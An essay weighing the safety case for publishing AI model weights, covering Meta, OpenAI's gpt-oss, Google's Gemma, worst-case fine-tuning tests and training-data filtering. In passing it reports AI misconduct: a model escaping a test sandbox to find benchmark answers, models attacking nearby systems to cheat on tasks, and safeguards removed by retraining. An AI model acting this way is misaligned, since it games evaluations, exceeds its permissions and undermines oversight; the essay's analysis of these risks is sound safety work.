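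Zuckerberg promises only that Meta will resume releasing "some" open-source models. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg says he doesn't want to make these decisions alone, and encourages other labs to adopt similar structures.

The board may prove to be a serious check, but there are reasons for caution. The essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company, according to the headline of Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Frazier (2026), in *Manifesto Destiny*, sympathises with the essay but recalls two earlier attempts by the company to share power. Facebook let users vote on some of its policies from 2009 but later dropped the scheme. He thinks its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts,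 has largely fallen short of expectations.

### The argument from concentrated power

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the labs' dispute that summer as a disagreement over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Zuckerberg firmly favors spreading it. In *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, Griffin and Wagner (2026) read him as challenging the vision that OpenAI and Anthropic champion.

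In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, however carefully a lab trained it, because people want different things and it would have to put some people's values above others'. Democracies deal with conflicting interests by letting people and institutions check each other. He wants the same for AI, with many agents that each pursue their own user's goals and several labs whose models have different values.

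He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and concludes that the most dangerous scenario is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

This is a strong argument for wide access, but it doesn't yet show that labs should publish weights. If everyone can rent the same AI lawyer through an API at a price they can afford, trials will be just as fair as if everyone had downloaded it. Meta could also carry out much of its own plan without publishing weights, including the free versions Zuckerberg promises for billions of people, the auction for those who want to pay for more computing power, and the private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information.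 The most dangerous scenario he describes involves models that labs never release in any form, so a lab that promptly sells access to its best model avoids a good part of that danger.

The argument supports publishing weights only if a company that controls access to a model also keeps the power that comes with it. A lab can close an account, raise its prices or change what the model will help with, and it could do so to favour itself or its government over its customers. An AI lawyer rented from a company is of little use in a lawsuit against that company. Publishing the weights removes this control. The argument applies especially to the strongest models, because someone with an older open model may still face an opponent with a better closed one. How much a three-month lag matters depends on how fast models are improving.

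This is probably the best reason for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to publish their frontier weights. It has at least three weaknesses.

Weights only give power to people who have computers to run them on. Two expensive desktop machines can run Muse Spark Open, while a large lab can run a similar model on many thousands of chips. Zuckerberg relies on this inequality when he argues that defenders against misuse will have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models. He also worries that an AI able to improve itself could use a fraction of the world's computing power to outmatch everyone else combined. Publishing the previous model would do little to stop that. To prevent it, he wants labs and cloud companies to build a great deal of computing capacity and devote most of it to people's own goals. Frazier sees a more ordinary obstacle in how people use AI. Fewer than 3 percent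 of American households pay for AI tools, and people who use the free ones mostly don't give them the long, complicated tasks Zuckerberg has in mind.

Some abilities, unlike skill in arguing a court case, also don't balance out when everyone has them. Two people who can each design a pathogen do not make each other harmless. Perhaps for this reason, Zuckerberg proposes separate measures for biology, such as controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". A developer could then withdraw a closed model, but not one whose weights it had already published.

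Zuckerberg proposes a safeguard that could work before a release. Labs would give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and lend it engineers to help fix weaknesses in critical systems. This would give defenders a head start even if the final weights became public. It seems most useful for software, where engineers can patch a flaw once they know about it.

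The third weakness is that governments could limit the labs' control over closed models in other ways. A government could require labs to serve customers on equal terms, or break up a company that became too powerful. Those remedies are reversible, but they rely on a government that is willing to confront the labs and can itself be trusted. Zuckerberg worries about government tyranny as well as corporate power, and someone who shares that worry has more reason to prefer weights that nobody can withdraw.

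Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that campaigns against Meta's business model, accepts Zuckerberg's argument about concentration and applies it to Meta. Its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, says that if everyone who uses AI ends up running a system designed by Meta, "even if it's fully open source, then we will have lost". He suspects that Meta is copying Google's Android strategy of winning the market with open-source software and then adding parts that Google controlled. Users could keep an old copy of Muse Spark Open, but would still depend on Meta for a better one. On this view, it is not enough for one company to publish its best models, and Meta's releases give its rivals another reason to publish theirs.

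## OpenAI and Google's middle course of publishing weaker models

Meta held Muse Spark 1.2 back for ten weeks and then published it. OpenAI and Google are more cautious. They train smaller models for public release and keep their strongest ones behind an API, even after newer models have replaced them. Both companies describe their open and closed models as complements. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) calls open versus closed AI "a false choice" and says the world needs both.

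### The argument for publishing weaker models

The best argument for this policy is that a model well behind the frontier can meet most of the demand for open weights. In April 2025 Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models, adjust response times, run models on their own premises and fully control their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

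Publishing a model adds little risk if it is about as capable as models people can already download. A lab that publishes such a model can provide most of the public benefit of publishing its frontier model, with a small fraction of the added risk. For example, a bank that distrusts Chinese software may get its first usable open model.

The delay also lets the lab see which kinds of misuse people attempt and which of them work. By the time it publishes a weaker model, customers have used closed models of similar ability for months.

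### OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI first held back its best weights in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a version with 124 million, because it worried that people would use the larger one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million one in August and the full model in November.

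OpenAI used the intervals between releases to study each size before publishing the next. People surveyed by Cornell University gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size, so the last step added little credibility. OpenAI also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing, so the staged release delayed public access to a model of that size by only about six months.

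GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI did not publish its weights and instead sold access through its first commercial API. The company said that the revenue would pay for research, that few customers could run such a large model themselves, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI still published some specialised models, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, but it released no open-weight language model for more than five years.

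In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower cost. Later that month a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing weights. He replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new strategy was not the company's highest priority, but people often quote the phrase without these qualifications. Willison reproduces the full reply.

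OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, after two delays. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token. The larger model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and it runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Both models come with an Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

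The larger gpt-oss model was strong for its size. On OpenAI's tests, it matched or beat o4-mini, a closed model less than four months old, at competition programming, general problem solving and tool use. It did better than o4-mini at competition mathematics and health questions. But o4-mini was smaller and cheaper than o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, and the company launched GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. The open models also handle only text, and OpenAI advised developers who wanted images or built-in tools to keep using its API.

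OpenAI withheld its training data and the methods behind its strongest models. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks OpenAI deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known architectural components to avoid revealing how its frontier models work. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with its most advanced techniques. This is compatible with Patel's account, because a rival cannot work out a training method from the finished weights. OpenAI also declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese open models and left that to outsiders.

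OpenAI's gpt-oss models show their complete chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, while ChatGPT users see a summary. OpenAI did not train this reasoning to look acceptable, because it thinks such training could teach a model to conceal bad behaviour. Researchers can therefore use gpt-oss to test ways of catching a model that plans to deceive its user, a public benefit that doesn't require frontier weights.

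### What OpenAI has published since

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, in the same two sizes and under the same licence as gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reads a content policy written by the customer and judges whether a message breaks it. A games forum could use it to flag cheating. The models are fine-tuned from gpt-oss and have roughly the same level of ability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, the company added no biological or cybersecurity data when training them and decided that its earlier worst-case tests still applied. OpenAI has also published a research model with 0.4 billion parameters, called circuit-sparsity.

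OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss by December 2026. Its listed releases from July to early November 2026 include GPT-5.6 and several GPT-6 models, none described as open-weight. In August, OpenAI used gpt-oss-120b as a test model when measuring the speed of its new Jalapeño chip, according to *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a new gpt-oss trained on the outputs of GPT-5.5.

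The gap between OpenAI's open and closed models has therefore grown a great deal. OpenAI launched its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, more than fifteen months after it released gpt-oss (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*).

OpenAI's public position has become more conditional too. In July 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that open source was part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that lets the United States evaluate new models quickly, manage their risks and get the most powerful tools to people who defend computer networks. OpenAI has not explained how open models would fit into this framework. The government might have to clear each one before release, or it might exempt models below some level of ability. Until the government adopts a framework, OpenAI can say it supports openness without committing to publish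 anything.

### Gemma beside Gemini

Google has published open-weight models under the name Gemma since February 2024, alongside its closed Gemini models. The latest generation, Gemma 4, came out in April 2026 in four sizes, the largest with 31 billion parameters. Google says in its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, that it sized the models for hardware people already own, from Android phones to workstations.

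Gemma 4 is the first Gemma generation released under Apache 2.0. Earlier versions had Google's own, more restrictive licence, which included a list of prohibited uses, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. Google dropped most of its contractual control over users in the same release that made the models much more capable. The loss for safety is probably small, and companies gained a licence that their lawyers already know.

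Google's own results on two tests suggest that Gemma 4 was about a year behind Gemini at release. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, reports that the 31-billion-parameter model scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 19.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Google reported 84.0% and 18.8% on the same tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it launched that model in March 2025. The gap has widened since Gemma 4's release, because Google launched Gemini 4 in October 2026, while Google DeepMind's official documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still presented Gemma 4 as the newest generation in late November.

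The difference looks smaller in everyday conversation. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives Arena scores for 19 June 2026 of 1451 for Gemma 4 31B and 1508 for the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Under the usual Elo formula, that 57-point lead means voters would prefer Fable 5 about 58% of the time. Many of their questions are presumably easy enough for both models to answer well. This suggests that ordinary users lose little with a weaker open model, which supports the case for publishing one. For the same reason, chat ratings are a poor guide to dangerous abilities, which depend on the hardest tasks.

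Google often adds to the Gemma family. On 3 June it released a 12-billion-parameter version for laptops (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). A week later it released a version that generates text up to four times faster (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*). Developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times by April, and the total passed one billion in August (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse*). Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly, but the growth was very fast.

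Google can remove an open model from its own services, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained to Google's chief executive that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her and linked to news articles that did not exist. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, saying it had meant Gemma for developers and not as a source of facts for consumers. It kept Gemma available through its API, and the weights stayed on public download sites, so anyone with a copy could still generate the same false answer. Google has since put the two largest Gemma 4 models in AI Studio.

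### How Google tests Gemma and secures its weights

Google says Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. According to the model card, the company's policies aim to prevent child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google ran the tests without safety filters, which is the right choice for a model that people will run without them, and found "minimal policy violations" across all sizes.

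These tests mainly cover how the model responds to requests for bad content, and show much less about what it could do for someone who has retrained it. Neither the model card nor the safety section of the technical report gives results for biological weapons or hacking, or says that Google fine-tuned a version for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Google may have run such tests privately, and a 31-billion-parameter model is less likely to be dangerous than a frontier one, but outsiders have to rely on Google's judgment of the risk.

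The company's rules for severe risks are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose version 3.1 appeared two weeks after Gemma 4. It defines "critical capability levels", Google's name for capability thresholds, and recommends how well a developer should protect the weights of a model that reaches each one. The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation:

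- For models that could contribute to severe harm through biological or similar weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google recommends level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups to RAND's level 2.
- For models that have substantially accelerated AI development, it recommends level 3.
- For models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, it recommends level 4, but says the whole industry would have to adopt it.

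The framework does not rule out open release above these thresholds, even though publishing the weights makes that protection pointless. Google can accept a lower level of security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". It can also consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker protection.

The exception is sensible in principle, because a threshold alone doesn't show how much a release would add to existing risk. But Google does not say how it would weigh the benefits against the risks, and it would make the judgement itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

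### How the two policies differ

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Largest recent open model | 117 billion parameters | 31 billion parameters |
| Gap at release | Level with a small closed model less than four months old, but behind the flagship | About a year behind Gemini on two hard tests |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 with a usage policy | Apache 2.0 since Gemma 4 |
| Frequency | One general-purpose release since 2019 | Four generations since 2024, with new versions in between |
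| Stated reason | Wide access, and a world that builds on American AI | Openness benefits Google, its users and the world |

OpenAI started with a smaller gap between its open and frontier models than Google did, but it let that gap grow while Google kept updating Gemma. By April 2026, Gemma 4 31B led gpt-oss-120b by 97 points on Arena, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* product page, despite having about a quarter as many parameters. That lead means winning about 64% of comparisons between the two. For a business choosing a model to build on, Google's regular updates may matter more than the quality of any single release.

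The two companies also give different reasons for publishing weights. OpenAI presents open weights largely as foreign policy. It argues that the country whose models others adopt will shape global standards, and it offers gpt-oss to governments that might otherwise choose "autocratic AI". Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog, presents the model as a continuation of the company's earlier open-source work, including Android and Kubernetes (a widely used system for running software across many computers). Google therefore has a reason to keep publishing whatever other countries do. OpenAI's reason is strongest when its model is among the best that a foreign government can download, which gpt-oss no longer is.

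Elon Musk's company xAI has tried a variant of this approach by publishing its former flagship models. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after launching the Grok chatbot, and those of Grok 2 in August 2025, a year after that model's launch and a month after Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 as its best model. Grok 2's year of public use gave better evidence about its behaviour than a developer can have for a new model such as gpt-oss, although it revealed little about what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

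Old flagships can be hard to run, however. Grok 2 was a download of about 500 gigabytes, and xAI's instructions called for eight graphics processors, while the larger of the two gpt-oss models, released the same month, needs one. xAI also forbade users to train other models with Grok 2, which Apache 2.0 allows. Releasing an old flagship shows competitors how the company designs its best models, and a model built for open release can avoid this. Old flagships are probably most useful to researchers who want to study a model that many people used.

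### Objections from both sides

Supporters of open weights can object that the middle course leaves OpenAI and Google in control. Each company decides how good its public model may be and when to replace it, and keeps a better one for paying customers. Neither has promised a maximum gap between the two models or a release schedule. A company that built its products on gpt-oss in 2025 can keep the model forever, but to get something better it must now change supplier or move to an API. Zuckerberg's worry about people with weak AI facing opponents with strong AI also applies in full.

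The policy doesn't serve OpenAI's foreign-policy aim especially well either. In the June 2026 Arena ranking that Google published, seven open-weight entries ranked above Gemma 4 31B, all of them Chinese. Each had at least 744 billion parameters, so Gemma did well for its size, and Google could very likely have published a stronger model if it had been willing to publish a bigger one. But a government that wants the most capable open model and can afford the hardware has little reason to choose Gemma or gpt-oss.

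People who favour closed weights can object that "weaker" only means weaker than the frontier. If a company always publishes models a year behind its best, its open models will reach every dangerous ability a year after its closed ones do. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026. An open model with the same abilities in September 2027 would be weaker than whatever OpenAI was selling by then, but it could still break into well-defended systems. The delay only postpones the danger unless defences improve in the meantime or other labs have already published something equivalent.

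I think this is the more serious objection, and OpenAI may already have run into it. OpenAI found that gpt-oss stayed below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework even after fine-tuning for misuse, and the company says this informed its decision to publish. But in the summer of 2025 it began treating its best closed models, including the reasoning version of GPT-5, as High in biology. An open model as good as GPT-5 might therefore fail the test that gpt-oss passed, which could be one reason why OpenAI has not published a successor.

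A company in that position can let the gap widen, or it can try to build an open model that is good at most things but lacks dangerous knowledge. OpenAI began doing this with gpt-oss by filtering some harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the training data. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out, because a good programmer knows much of what an attacker needs to know.

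## Whether safety tests can clear a model for irreversible release

Developers usually test a model in the form they plan to release. But an attacker can change an open-weight model before using it, so developers may learn little about the attacker's version by testing the original.

The British government's AI Security Institute found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. A high refusal rate therefore suggests that safeguards will stop ordinary users, but it is weak evidence that they will stop determined ones.

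Worst-case testing measures what a model can do without its safeguards, on the assumption that someone will remove them. To justify an open release, the developer has to show that the model is too weak to cause severe harm even after someone retrains it, or that it adds little to what people can already download. Both are hard to show, because a test may miss an ability that a more thorough test would bring out. The developer also has to be more confident than it would need to be for an API release, because it cannot undo an open release if its conclusion turns out to be wrong.

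### Why OpenAI delayed gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best-documented case. According to heise online, Altman announced in March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight model. In June he postponed the release until later in the summer without mentioning safety, writing on X that the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss days before the planned launch. Altman wrote that his team needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, who led the research, said the standard was high because "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could never retire the model (The Decoder's *OpenAI will debut an open-weight LLM soon and launch a browser* (2025)). OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later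 than it had planned in early July.

### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested several altered versions of the larger gpt-oss model. One no longer refused requests. They trained two others to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, one in biology and one in hacking. The biology version could search the web. The hacking version practised on "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program.

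"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who has technical experts, good training software, specialist data and perhaps a seven-figure budget for computing power, but who cannot train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, since OpenAI needed 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. An attacker with a few million dollars could spend about as much on altering the model as OpenAI spent on computing power to make it.

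The researchers compared the altered versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework in both fields. A model rated High in biology can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. If an altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it would presumably be below High too.

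### What the tests found

The altered biology model beat the expert baseline on long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat, but it was much worse at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. On ProtocolQA, a set of such troubleshooting questions, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI made another set, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and could not be found online. No model reached 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

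The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run four more tests, on which the two models scored about the same on average.

Training the model for hacking achieved very little. The altered model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Needing that many attempts would deter someone who has to stay unnoticed on a live system, but not necessarily someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer.

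The failures came mostly from the model losing time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. Better general-purpose agents make fewer of these mistakes, so a later open-weight model could be a much better hacker even if its developer never tried to make it one.

### How OpenAI decided to publish

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss-120b largely on whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance open models' biological capabilities.

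OpenAI's assessment of the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss depended on which other open models were available. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the altered version of gpt-oss beat by about three to five points on SecureBio's tests. Partway through the review, two Chinese companies published Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which reduced the marginal risk. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not a significant advance over them.

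Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small steps like this could add up to High or Critical levels over a series of releases, and they want developers to consider absolute risk too.

In one respect, the comparison probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models for misuse, and it tested them without the web search that gpt-oss had, so their scores probably understate how dangerous they could be made.

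### What outside reviewers criticised

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods: SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had one hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

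OpenAI made some substantial changes. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, created a new test whose answers were not online, replaced an outdated virology test and tried a stronger setup for the hacking model. It rejected a proposal to measure how much an open model could help with questions that a closed model refuses to answer. OpenAI said that closed models seldom refused the mostly harmless questions in its tests, so the measurement would reveal little. This is probably true of the tests, but a real attacker could still use both kinds of model together.

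The most serious criticism came from METR (2025), which asked OpenAI what scores would put a model at the High level. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them, and called the decision holistic. The omission matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Outsiders can see that the altered gpt-oss was about as good as o3, but not how close o3 was to the High threshold. By 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI was treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

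The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its report. It removed one passage at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's figures add up to eight. METR considered five of its six urgent requests met and the sixth, on thresholds, partly met.

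Even so, the case for clearing gpt-oss for release was good, because the simulated attacker was strong, the results were consistent across many tests, and similar models were already public. But outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's judgment about how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

### How long a clearance lasts

METR notes that OpenAI's tests did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a well-meaning company that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result. A biology start-up might retrain the model for its own research, then publish it and give everyone else a more dangerous model to build on.

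Moonshot's models show how much heavy retraining can achieve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a mass of text. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, while a version of K3.1 Pro trained with no hacking material removed solved 90.5%, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and K3.1 Pro on 23 October, just over three months later.

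Moonshot knows its model better than anyone and probably spent much more than the attacker OpenAI imagined. But K3's weights are public, so a state or another well-equipped lab could in principle have made a similar improvement. A test of K3 in July would probably not have revealed that such an improvement was possible. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation by the British institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before the planned release of the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, K3 failed in all 41 tasks to run its own code on the target, the most severe outcome. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in an average of 20. The article suggested on this basis that the alarm about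 open models might exceed the threat, which was reasonable for K3 as it stood in July.

A worst-case test covers only the training methods and budgets of its time, but the release is permanent. This is less of a problem for a model well below the frontier, such as gpt-oss, because by the time someone works out how to get much more from it, attackers will probably have a better open model to start from. A lab that publishes its strongest model can't count on that, so it needs a larger margin below the threshold.

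Keeping a model behind an API for a while before publishing its weights can reveal some problems. Moonshot allowed up to 11 days for K3 and 12 for K3.1 Pro, while Meta took ten weeks over Muse Spark 1.2. In August, after Moonshot's planned date for releasing the weights, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. A longer wait might have revealed this while Moonshot could still fix it for everyone. The Chinese developer Z.ai postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so capable at hacking. Z.ai had trained it to find security flaws, hoping to make it better at programming, and it also became highly capable of exploiting them.

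### What happens above a threshold

OpenAI's tests of Astra had the opposite result from its tests of gpt-oss. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system.

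OpenAI can sell a model rated Critical if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that Astra's did. The next table lists the main safeguards. Its last column is an inference from how each safeguard works, because OpenAI's announcement does not discuss publishing Astra's weights.

| Safeguard for Astra | Where it operates | What would remain after publication |
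|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Works until someone retrains the model |
| Classifiers that detect cyber misuse | OpenAI's servers | Nothing, unless each host adds its own |
| Stricter limits for higher-risk accounts | OpenAI's account system | Nothing |
| Advanced cyber work for approved users only | OpenAI's account system | Nothing |
| Training to stay within authorised limits | In the weights | Works for holders who leave it alone |
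| Monitoring that stops unauthorised actions | OpenAI's servers | Only what the holder chooses to run |
| Round-the-clock response to new attacks | OpenAI's staff | Fixes for holders who install them |

Most of these safeguards need someone to control access, and the ones in the weights are not enough alone. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. When the model runs on OpenAI's servers, classifiers can catch some of those.

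Another danger is that the model itself attacks something without permission, and publishing its weights would do less to weaken protection against that. OpenAI tested for this behaviour by giving models extremely hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. An unaltered copy of Astra would behave the same way for a company that downloaded it, but the company would have to provide its own monitoring.

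A Critical model therefore probably couldn't meet OpenAI's requirements as a public download, at least with current methods. Access to the weights could still be controlled outside OpenAI's own servers, for example by a government cyber agency that held them under contract and ran the monitoring itself. But anyone can run a public download without those controls, so the developer would have to make sure the model lacked the dangerous ability before releasing it.

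Under the threshold, uncertainty also has different consequences for the two kinds of release. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in August, it could delay Astra, strengthen the safeguards and still sell it. The developer of an open model cannot add a safeguard that an attacker couldn't remove, so if it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it should treat the model as having failed the test.

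OpenAI has warned that its hosted safeguards may slow or stop harmless work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Running the same model locally would let both security engineers and criminals avoid these interruptions.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing an ability is more promising than training a model not to use it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. They compared these with a model trained on all the data.

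The filter works in two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of technical terms, which takes little computation and clears more than 90% of documents. A small language model then checks the documents that contain two or more of the terms and selects which to remove. The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every flagged document, about 8% of the initial training data.

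The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They stayed that way through as many as 10,000 updates to the weights (steps) in further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. People can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps, so this is a large improvement. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which led the work, says the researchers were surprised by how little the filtering harmed unrelated knowledge.

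The experiment has important limits:

- Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which is perhaps $100 of computing power. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend at least ten thousand times as much.
- The models were small and weak, and the researchers tested factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project.
- The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in front of them, and no combination of defences held against every attack.
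- Filtering seems to work for precise facts, which come from relatively few documents. It does not reliably prevent general behaviour such as writing abuse.

O'Brien and colleagues answer the third point by saying that a person who can find the dangerous text could read it without a model's help. This is convincing for a small model that can only repeat what it finds, but less so for a frontier model, which might combine hundreds of papers that a novice would not understand.

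OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, for which it filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, and performed similarly to o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. This is probably because halving a dataset leaves most of its facts in the remaining half, whereas O'Brien's filters tried to remove nearly everything on the topic. Larger models may also be able to infer more of what is missing. Nobody has shown publicly that strict filtering can keep hazardous knowledge out of a frontier-sized model when a well-funded attacker tries to put it back.

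### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules

A developer that filters dual-use knowledge out of its training data makes a weaker model for everyone, including vaccine researchers. If it wants a full version for trusted customers and a safer one for the public, it has to train two models. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way around this that Anthropic worked on with AE Studio, a software and research company.

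The method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology neurons change. Most of what it learns about virology is therefore stored in those neurons, which the developer can delete afterwards. With four subjects, one training run produces 16 possible models, because each subject's neurons can be kept or deleted.

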